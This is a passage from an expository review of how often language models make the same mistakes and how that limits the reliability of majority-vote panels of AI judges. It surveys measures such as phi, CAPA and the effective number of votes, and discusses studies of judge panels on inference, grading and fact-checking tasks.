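
where pᵢ is voter i's accuracy and dᵢ the probability that it votes. The first sum measures the expected lead of the right answer. Voters who are worse than chance reduce that lead, and practice makes them likely to abstain. Given competent enough voters who do not abstain too often, the bound approaches 1 as the group grows.

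The bound is very loose. For 100 voters who are each right 70% of the time and all vote, it guarantees a 77% chance that the majority is right after nine practice rounds and only a 33% chance after 99, although the true chance is above 99.9% in both cases. Longer practice weakens the guarantee because the proof allows for the possibility that every practice answer affects whether a voter takes part.

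The theorem also assumes that the voters' private answers are independent given the truth. Abstention of this kind would not help the 85/20 panel. After enough practice, every judge on it would learn that it is right 72% of the time and vote on traps as readily as on other items. To abstain on traps, the judges would have to recognise each one, which is difficult if traps are hard items that look easy.

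### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software reliability researchers reached the same mathematics in a different way. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x), the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, is 1 minus item-specific accuracy, with the input replacing S. The variance in difficulty in their formula is also the numerator of phi. A vote among a very large number of programs therefore fails on inputs where θ(x) is above one half and is right where it is below.

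Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs extends to a majority of three, which fails on a random input with probability

E[3θ² − 2θ³].

A small panel can therefore fail often on a difficult input even if most programs handle it correctly. If θ(x) is 0.3, a majority of three fails on that input 21.6% of the time, while a majority of 27 fails less than 2% of the time.

Adding voters would have helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. No more than eight of the 27 student programs failed on any single test input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But on the two inputs where eight programs failed, about a fifth of all possible three-program panels include at least two that failed.

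A mistake in the specification, by contrast, would have led every team that followed it to write a program that failed on the affected inputs. On those inputs, θ(x) would have been close to 1, and a vote among any number of programs would have failed.

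## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure how often language models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing the answers. Their figures are hard to compare because each measure of shared error leaves something out.

### Same question or same answer

Phi doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models gave. The earlier pair of judges, with a phi of 0.5, are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If each question has four options, they might give the same wrong answer every time they both err, or never. Phi is 0.5 in both cases, but comparing their answers would reveal none of the shared errors in the first case and all of them in the second.

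Another common measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong. If wrong answers were uniformly random, two of them would match with probability 1/(K − 1) on a question with K options, which is one third when K = 4. But some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of wrong answers fall on one option and 15% on each of the other two, models that err independently will match on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of their shared errors.

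Some wrong answers attract many models, and Tieman and Markou (2026) adjust for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match by chance. A pair scores above zero only if it shares more wrong answers than this baseline predicts. This is a good way to find unusually similar pairs, but a mistake that every model makes is included in the baseline, so the score doesn't count it. Such a mistake would still mislead anyone who used one model to check another.

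How similar models' open-ended responses appear also depends on the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) re-examined a claim that different models write strikingly similar responses. The original work had used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained.

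The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong also doesn't reflect how often both are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only three of 1,000 questions would score 100% if they gave the same answer all three times. Tieman and Markou therefore multiply this rate by the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is. For the two judges above, that chance is 12/28, or 43%. If they give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the product is 26%.

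### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that takes account of accuracy, of which wrong answer each model gives and of how confident it is. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

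Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. For one question, this is the sum of p1(o) · p2(o) over all options o, and CAPA uses the average over questions. Chance agreement is

a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(K − 1),

where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. It assumes that the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

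If the two judges above are always fully confident, their chance agreement on four-option questions is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. CAPA then depends on how often their wrong answers match:

| Shared errors with the same answer | Phi | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 72% | 0.19 |
| One third | 0.5 | 76% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.40 |
| All | 0.5 | 84% | 0.54 |

CAPA is positive even in the first row, because the judges are right together more often than independent judges would be. When there are only two options and the judges have equal error rates and full confidence, CAPA equals phi.

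Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, two identical copies of a model can have a CAPA of zero. Suppose each copy gives the right option a probability of 80% on every two-option question. Their observed agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the same as their chance agreement. Zero is a reasonable score if each copy draws its answers at random from these probabilities, since their errors are then independent. But using probabilities also means that CAPA can rise just because models become more confident, even if the answers they favour stay the same. Tempting wrong options raise it too, because its chance level doesn't account for them.

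### The effective number of votes

The formula for the effective number of votes comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each of k judges is wrong with probability p, so that every error record has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the share of judges who are wrong includes k such variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average phi · p(1 − p). Dividing the total by k² gives

Var(share wrong) = p(1 − p) · [1 + (k − 1) · phi] / k.

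For n independent judges, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when

n = k / [1 + (k − 1) · phi],

which is the effective number of votes. Kohli checked the formula against a version that doesn't assume roughly equal correlations between judges, and got 2.16 votes instead of 2.18.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average phi of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations that validated labels for online shopping data. At that correlation, the 21 judges provide 2.6 effective votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise the total above 1/phi, or about 2.8.

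This number describes the noise in an average and does not by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote, as the 85/20 and 98/46 panels showed. Among real panels, the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its judges, while Kohli's nine judges, with 2.2 effective votes, did no better than their best member.

### Evidence from over 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, where every question has four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly all pairs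 of models agreed more often than chance on both leaderboards. The chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, so some of the excess agreement may come from the questions themselves.

A regression then related each pair's agreement on errors to what the models had in common:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
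| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Accuracy mattered more on HELM, while shared origins mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many adaptations of the same base models. The regressions explained 61% of the variation between pairs of models on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. Some pairs were more alike than any known link would suggest. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models.

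In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But the researchers compared every model with the same human ratings, so an unusually harsh human rating would make all the models seem too generous, which could raise the correlation.

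### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues studied the link between accuracy and similarity in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. The models' rising confidence could contribute to this trend, but the researchers found consistent trends with other similarity measures.

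Wrong answer keys could also contribute. Suppose that 3% of four-option questions have the wrong key and that two models always give the true answer to these, so both are marked wrong. On all other questions, they err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If each model errs on 40% of those other questions, the two will give the same answer on 44% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each errs on only 10%, that share rises to 84%, because most of the questions that both are marked wrong on now have wrong keys. The models would seem to converge on the same errors just by becoming more accurate.

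*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a similar trend in a task with no right answer, selecting sentences from a text, so answer keys can't explain it. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than human readers did. This is evidence that the models' choices are converging, though not necessarily their mistakes.

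Tests of newer models still find strong correlations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured phi for 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight models and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The table gives average phi in these studies and in *SynthAVE*.

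| | All pairs | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models from different families make somewhat less correlated errors, but the difference is sometimes tiny and may matter little in practice. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two probes both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when their models came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. Correlation accounted for only about half of these shared errors, and the rest would have occurred by chance given the probes' error rates.

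Chen also tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 competition mathematics problems. The average phi was 0.53, and all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model with one hidden common factor, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1%. Fitting every pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. Pairwise measures can therefore understate how often a large group fails together. But 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few wrong answer keys or grading errors could account for much of the gap.

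Agreement on the same wrong answer can be higher still. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research, using different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An event that nobody could foresee also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so some correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

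### Judges that share the errors they look for

Kim and colleagues examined what happens when one model's answers serve as the key for grading another. The difference between the grade and the true accuracy is

P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, graded model right).

Suppose a judge model accepts another model's answer when it matches its own, and that the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and the graded model on 60%. If their errors are independent and random, both are wrong on 8% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of these, so the judge wrongly accepts about 2.7% of answers. It also wrongly rejects 12%, so the grade is about 51%, below the true 60%. If both are instead wrong on 16% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge wrongly accepts 9.6% and wrongly rejects only 4%, so the grade is 65.6%. On the leaderboards,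 judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. They measured each model's accuracy, and its CAPA with each judge, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

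The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and the models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this was due to accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for all of them.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But the judges need not favour similar models as such. A judge that would itself give a particular wrong answer will approve that answer from any model, and similar models are more likely to give it. A judge might also favour a familiar writing style, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of shared errors. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because a model that chooses the wrong option may still answer correctly in free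 text.

### Where the shared errors come from

Hard questions make models fail together, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong answer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that a baseline allowing for difficulty matched the observed pattern of shared failures more closely than one that treated all examples alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions. In Kohli's data, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on the items where the models had 2.2. Ambiguous items should confuse people too, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole cause of the models' shared errors. However, the comparison favours the annotators because their majority set the gold label.

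Errors in the answer key can make models appear to miss the same questions and choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models missed. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Some of the unanimous answers may be correct answers that the key marks wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question where the key is B but all four models tested answered D. It lists shared pretraining biases, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes of shared errors, but doesn't separate them.

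The way researchers run a test can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options, and it came mainly from one small model. Within a single model, answers tended to be right or wrong together only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

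Shared post-training seems to amplify similarity without creating it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) varied the data used for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Changing the data could reveal or strengthen similarity between outputs but could not introduce it, and prompting alone brought out the same similarity in models that had only been pretrained. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that the trend towards similar errors is stronger in instruction-tuned models. But Fortier and colleagues studied open-ended responses, which can be similar without being wrong.

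Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could pass on mistakes directly. Goel and colleagues tried to rule it out by comparing only models from different developers, but a developer could still have trained on a competitor's outputs. Tieman and Markou suggest distillation as a cause, along with similar data, architectures and training methods, but call this an intuition. None of these studies measures the effect of distillation separately.

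The evidence on shared training data is older and comes from smaller models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data or a base model makes outcomes more alike, but considered this an incomplete explanation. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared image classifiers of similar accuracy and found that the more their training differed, the less correlated their errors were. The pairs whose training differed most usually differed in both method and dataset, so the results don't show the effect of the data alone.

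*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared small language models pretrained on Wikipedia and books with models pretrained only on the text of the task at hand, keeping the architecture and later training the same. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but the errors of two models with different kinds of pretraining were significantly less correlated than those of two models with the same kind. The corpora also differed in size by a factor of 10 to 500.

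Separate pretraining runs might make models' errors differ, even with the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus and the random seed across 150 small models with the same architecture and post-training. They found that a model's particular pretraining run affected which harmful requests it refused much more than its corpus did. Krishna and colleagues' comparison may mix these two effects, because models fine-tuned from one off-the-shelf model share both its pretraining run and its corpus. To separate the effects for factual mistakes, researchers would need to pretrain several models on each corpus and compare their wrong answers, which none of these studies did with large models.

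## What majority-vote panels of AI judges deliver

In a panel of AI judges, each model gets the same item and instructions and answers without seeing the others' answers. A fixed rule then combines the answers into one verdict. Panels that give scores can use the mean or median instead of a majority vote. A panel meant to keep out bad outputs can require unanimity, as the committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) do before accepting a piece of database code.

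Whether a panel is worth using depends on what it would replace. It may be more accurate than its average member, less accurate than its best one, and far less accurate than a panel of independent voters would be.

### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued for replacing GPT-4, which many researchers then used as their only judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In the main test, each judge saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Human annotators judged the same answers. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

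| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, and beat the average of its own members by 0.02 to 0.03 on each. It beat its best member by only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and on the third its best member, Haiku, beat it by 0.006. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

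Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor performance on a simple task, comparing an answer with a reference. On Natural Questions, each of the smaller models also beat GPT-4. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of just making the comparison. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on that dataset from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap to the panel.

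No single member of the panel was best on all three sets, so a user who didn't know which to trust lost little by using all of them. The panel also cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4. On one set of harder questions, every judge's scores were highest, relative to the human annotators' scores, when it marked its own answers. The panel reduced this bias because only one of its three members wrote the answer. Across the harder questions, the gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied between models with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

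### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli applied a stricter test, comparing a panel of nine judges with its best member and with independent voters. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets, all with labels from 100 people per item. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two explanations better connects two observations. The judges also answered 1,000 items from RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses to a prompt and the gold label doesn't come from a vote.

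| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel and its best member, Qwen3-32B, were almost equally accurate, with scores two items apart out of 1,000. On the other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The panel still beat the judges' average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI by 4.5 points.

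The predictions in the last row come from a simulation. For the inference datasets, Kohli proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the items into three groups of about equal size by how much the human annotators disagreed, as a measure of difficulty.
2. For each judge and each group, tabulate how often the judge gives each answer when the gold label is "follows", "contradicts" or "neither".
3. For each item, draw nine answers from these tables, independently of one another, and take the majority.
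4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

The simulated judges match the real ones in accuracy, in bias towards particular answers, and in which groups of items they get wrong most often, but their errors are otherwise independent of one another.

If nine independent judges were each right 67.5% of the time, the right answer would get at least five votes on 87% of items. With three possible answers, it can also win with four votes if the wrong votes are split between the other two. This raises the panel's accuracy to about 94% if wrong votes fall on the two wrong answers equally often. The real panel got little of this benefit because its members often chose the same wrong answer.

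### Unanimous mistakes

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts, so even one such mistake among 319 would be unlikely. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but didn't all give the same answer. Kohli found that in about half of the 51 items the whole panel got wrong, judges saw a contradiction where the annotators saw none. A majority vote can't correct this tendency if all the judges share it.

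Groups of five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, and the full panel of nine had only 2.18. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o. Some of that gain may be luck, since it is the best of nine results, but it makes sense that removing one of several judges with similar errors would help.

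Choosing one judge from each family didn't help either. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven. The correlation (phi) was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. The best models of each family tend to get the easy items right, so their errors fall mostly on the same hard ones.

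Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Reasoning may instead have led the models to interpret the sentences more strictly than the annotators did, which would also count as a shared error in the test.

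### How much the study proves

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can tell which judge is best without gold labels. Someone who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for MNLI because it was the best judge on SNLI would have got 68.3% accuracy, 3.7 points below the panel of nine. Picking the highest of nine scores also favours judges who were lucky on those items, but luck could hardly explain a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

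A more serious problem is that some of the gold labels are debatable, so the judges may not have been wrong on those items. Of the 51 MNLI items on which every judge's answer differed from the gold label, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the annotators.

Two results suggest that doubtful labels aren't the main cause. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The correlation was even higher on RewardBench, whose labels don't rely on a majority of annotators.

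Difficulty is harder to rule out, because human disagreement is only a rough measure of what is hard for models. With three groups, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten, it accounted for 13.5% on MNLI and up to a third on the other inference datasets. The 94% prediction is best understood as what judges with unrelated blind spots could achieve. A better voting rule could not reach it with the same judges, and the more sophisticated rules Kohli tried closed little of the gap.

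The finding that people's errors are much less correlated should also be treated with caution. Kohli didn't have records of ten people who each labelled every item, so the human figure of 5.8 effective votes on MNLI comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100. This method treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether some of them shared habits. A real panel of ten people with the same training might have made more similar mistakes.

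### Thirty-two newer judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using the same three inference datasets and 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel was more than three times as large, but the effective number of votes stayed at about two.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
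| Average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Panel of 32 | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Panel of the five most accurate | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

The full panel was 2.4 to 5.3 points more accurate than its average member, but beat its best member only on SNLI. A panel of the five most accurate judges beat the best judge on every dataset, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the researchers picked the five using the same items on which they tested them.

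Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, which avoids relying on doubtful gold labels. If 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another, 30% say neither and 10% see a contradiction, a good panel would divide its votes in about the same way. They measured the squared difference between the panel's shares and the human shares. For m people picked at random, this squared difference averages J/m, where J reflects how much people disagree. The panel's effective size on this measure is therefore the number of people whose labels would, on average, be as far from the full set of 100 human labels as the panel's votes are.

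Together, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.7 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A large panel thus has limited value even when no single answer is treated as correct.

The researchers also compared 2,000 random panels of nine judges with 2,000 panels of nine that had at most one judge per family. They measured how varied each panel's errors were by how many separate patterns the errors formed. Errors in the panels with at most one judge per family were about 2% more varied on SNLI and AlphaNLI, and no more varied on MNLI. This agrees with Kohli's result that choosing judges from different developers does not reliably lead to different mistakes.

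### What a missing gain can and can't reveal

Some researchers infer that models are dependent when voting fails to improve accuracy. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, combined models that classify the tone of financial news as positive, negative or undecided. The models ranged from the small language models FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Majority voting improved accuracy marginally at best, and the researchers concluded that the models were not independent.

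If majority voting doesn't make a panel of AI judges more accurate, the judges may not be independent, but the missing gain doesn't prove it. The version of the jury theorem used to predict a gain also assumes that the judges are equally accurate, so either assumption could be false. Even independent judges can do worse together than their best member if they differ enough in accuracy.

Some kinds of dependence make a majority more accurate than independence would, so Lefort and colleagues are wrong to state, as a corollary, that a majority of dependent voters should not beat the best voter. Measuring how dependent the voters are requires comparing their errors item by item.

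A gain from majority voting likewise doesn't show that the voters are independent. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide from recordings of city council meetings whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. The final label was a majority vote of three classifiers. It was right for 87.7% of 1,761 speakers, and it agreed with the consensus of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The whole procedure was more accurate than a single pass through the recordings, but it also gave the model better examples and let it refine its own predictions, so the vote accounts for only part of the gain. Voters that share a model can still make some separate mistakes, for example because they process different parts of the meeting.

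### Marking open-ended work

Most of these tests have a short list of possible answers. Judges of essays, conversations or medical advice can differ in more ways, which could make their errors less correlated, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on nine sets of human-rated texts, including learners' essays, chatbot conversations and replies to health questions. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Two others were "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted rating without writing any text. A jury that took the median of the judges' ratings was never significantly more accurate than the best of those judges. This held when the language models reasoned for longer and when larger models replaced them.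 Some samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

The essay results show that a jury can fail when most of its members err in the same direction. Human raters placed 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels of a five-level scale, but none of the three inexpensive language models placed more than 4.2% there. Taking the median of the models' marks would not correct this, because all three marked too low. The Decider matched the human mark exactly in up to 51% of cases, about as often as one human rater matched the others, while the three language models matched it in 14% to 30%. In a vote among all four, the three language models would usually have outvoted the more accurate Decider.

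Using judges with different designs didn't prevent shared mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors on the seven sets that use graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with an expected 50% if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters themselves disagreed, so some may be matters of opinion. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, in which case better instructions would help more than additional judges.

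In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored diagnoses that other models had made for hospital patients. The jury's average scores generally agreed well with 300 scores from panels of medical experts, but were consistently stricter. To correct for this, the researchers calibrated the jury against the expert scores. Averaging could not have removed the bias because it only evens out differences between judges.

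In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared two replies to the same hateful post. OLMo 2 32B agreed best with experts, but its average kappa with them was only 0.107, compared with 0.390 with 11 other models. Anyone who took agreement among these judges as a sign of quality would greatly overestimate how far experts shared their view. But if the experts often disagreed with each other, no judge could have agreed closely with all of them.

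The clearest gain is in marking law exams. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 27 models with the examiners who mark German law exams. Pooling several models matched the examiners' marks better than any single model did, by as much as 0.15 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Marks on a long scale leave room for many small individual errors, the kind that averaging removes best. Examiners' marks are noisy too. When many examiners marked the same law answers, the harshest and most generous marks differed by an average of 6.5 points on a 0–18 scale. Zubaer and colleagues use the median of three judges to mark their own benchmark of legal essays.

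### Judges who can look up the answer

Missing knowledge is a common cause of error that a panel's users can remove. In Verga and colleagues' main test, every judge had a reference answer, while Kohli's judges had to rely on what they already knew. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured the effect of this difference by giving the same judges the same false claims with and without evidence.

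The main panel consisted of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers created false claims by changing a number or a name in true statements. To exclude claims that were too hard, they counted unanimous verdicts only on claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected. Without evidence, all three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. They all accepted 3.1% of the claims with a wrong name, about 18 times the expected rate. When given a trusted reference passage, they never unanimously accepted a false claim of either kind.

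That test was easy, because each passage directly contradicted the altered detail. A harder one used 190 scientific claims that published research contradicts. The small models unanimously accepted 10 of them without evidence and none when they could read the abstract of the relevant paper. A panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 without evidence, so greater size did not prevent these errors. A majority of the larger models accepted 44 of the false claims without evidence, but only 2 still passed after the models checked every claim the majority had accepted against the abstracts.

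The judges made far fewer errors with evidence, but those errors remained somewhat correlated, with an average phi of 0.11 for the small models when they read the abstracts. The quality of the evidence also mattered. When a basic keyword search supplied it, the small panel accepted about 2% of the false scientific claims instead of 21%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

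Reference passages can also distract judges from mistakes they would otherwise notice. Zhou and Lin wrote 300 false claims that contradicted themselves. The majority accepted 1.3% of these without passages and 13.8% with them, perhaps because judges who had a passage checked the claim against it and paid less attention to whether the claim made sense.

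## Inferring the truth from votes that are not independent

Most items that a panel judges have no reference answer or gold label. The votes still carry some information about which judges are reliable, because accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Statisticians have long used this agreement to estimate error rates without knowing any true answers. Their standard methods assume that judges' errors are independent given the truth, and the estimates can be badly wrong when the errors are dependent.

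### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges each say which of two responses is better, A or B. The responses come in random order, so A is better half the time, and each judge is equally accurate whichever is better. Let judge i be right with probability pi, and let the judge's margin be ai = 2pi − 1, the rate of right answers minus the rate of wrong ones. Let mij be the rate at which judges i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

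mij = [pi·pj + (1 − pi)(1 − pj)] − [pi(1 − pj) + (1 − pi)pj] = ai · aj.

Anyone can measure m12, m13 and m23 from the votes alone. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of a1, so

a1 = √(m12 · m13 / m23),

and the same steps give a2 and a3.

For example, suppose the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their margins are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Someone who knew only these three rates could calculate m12 = 0.48, m13 = 0.32 and m23 = 0.24. The formula then gives a1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. It also recovers the other two accuracies exactly.

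Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other at the same three rates as judges who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. *Embroid* (2023), which applies this "triplet method" to noisy labels, rules out the lower accuracies by assuming that every source is better than random.

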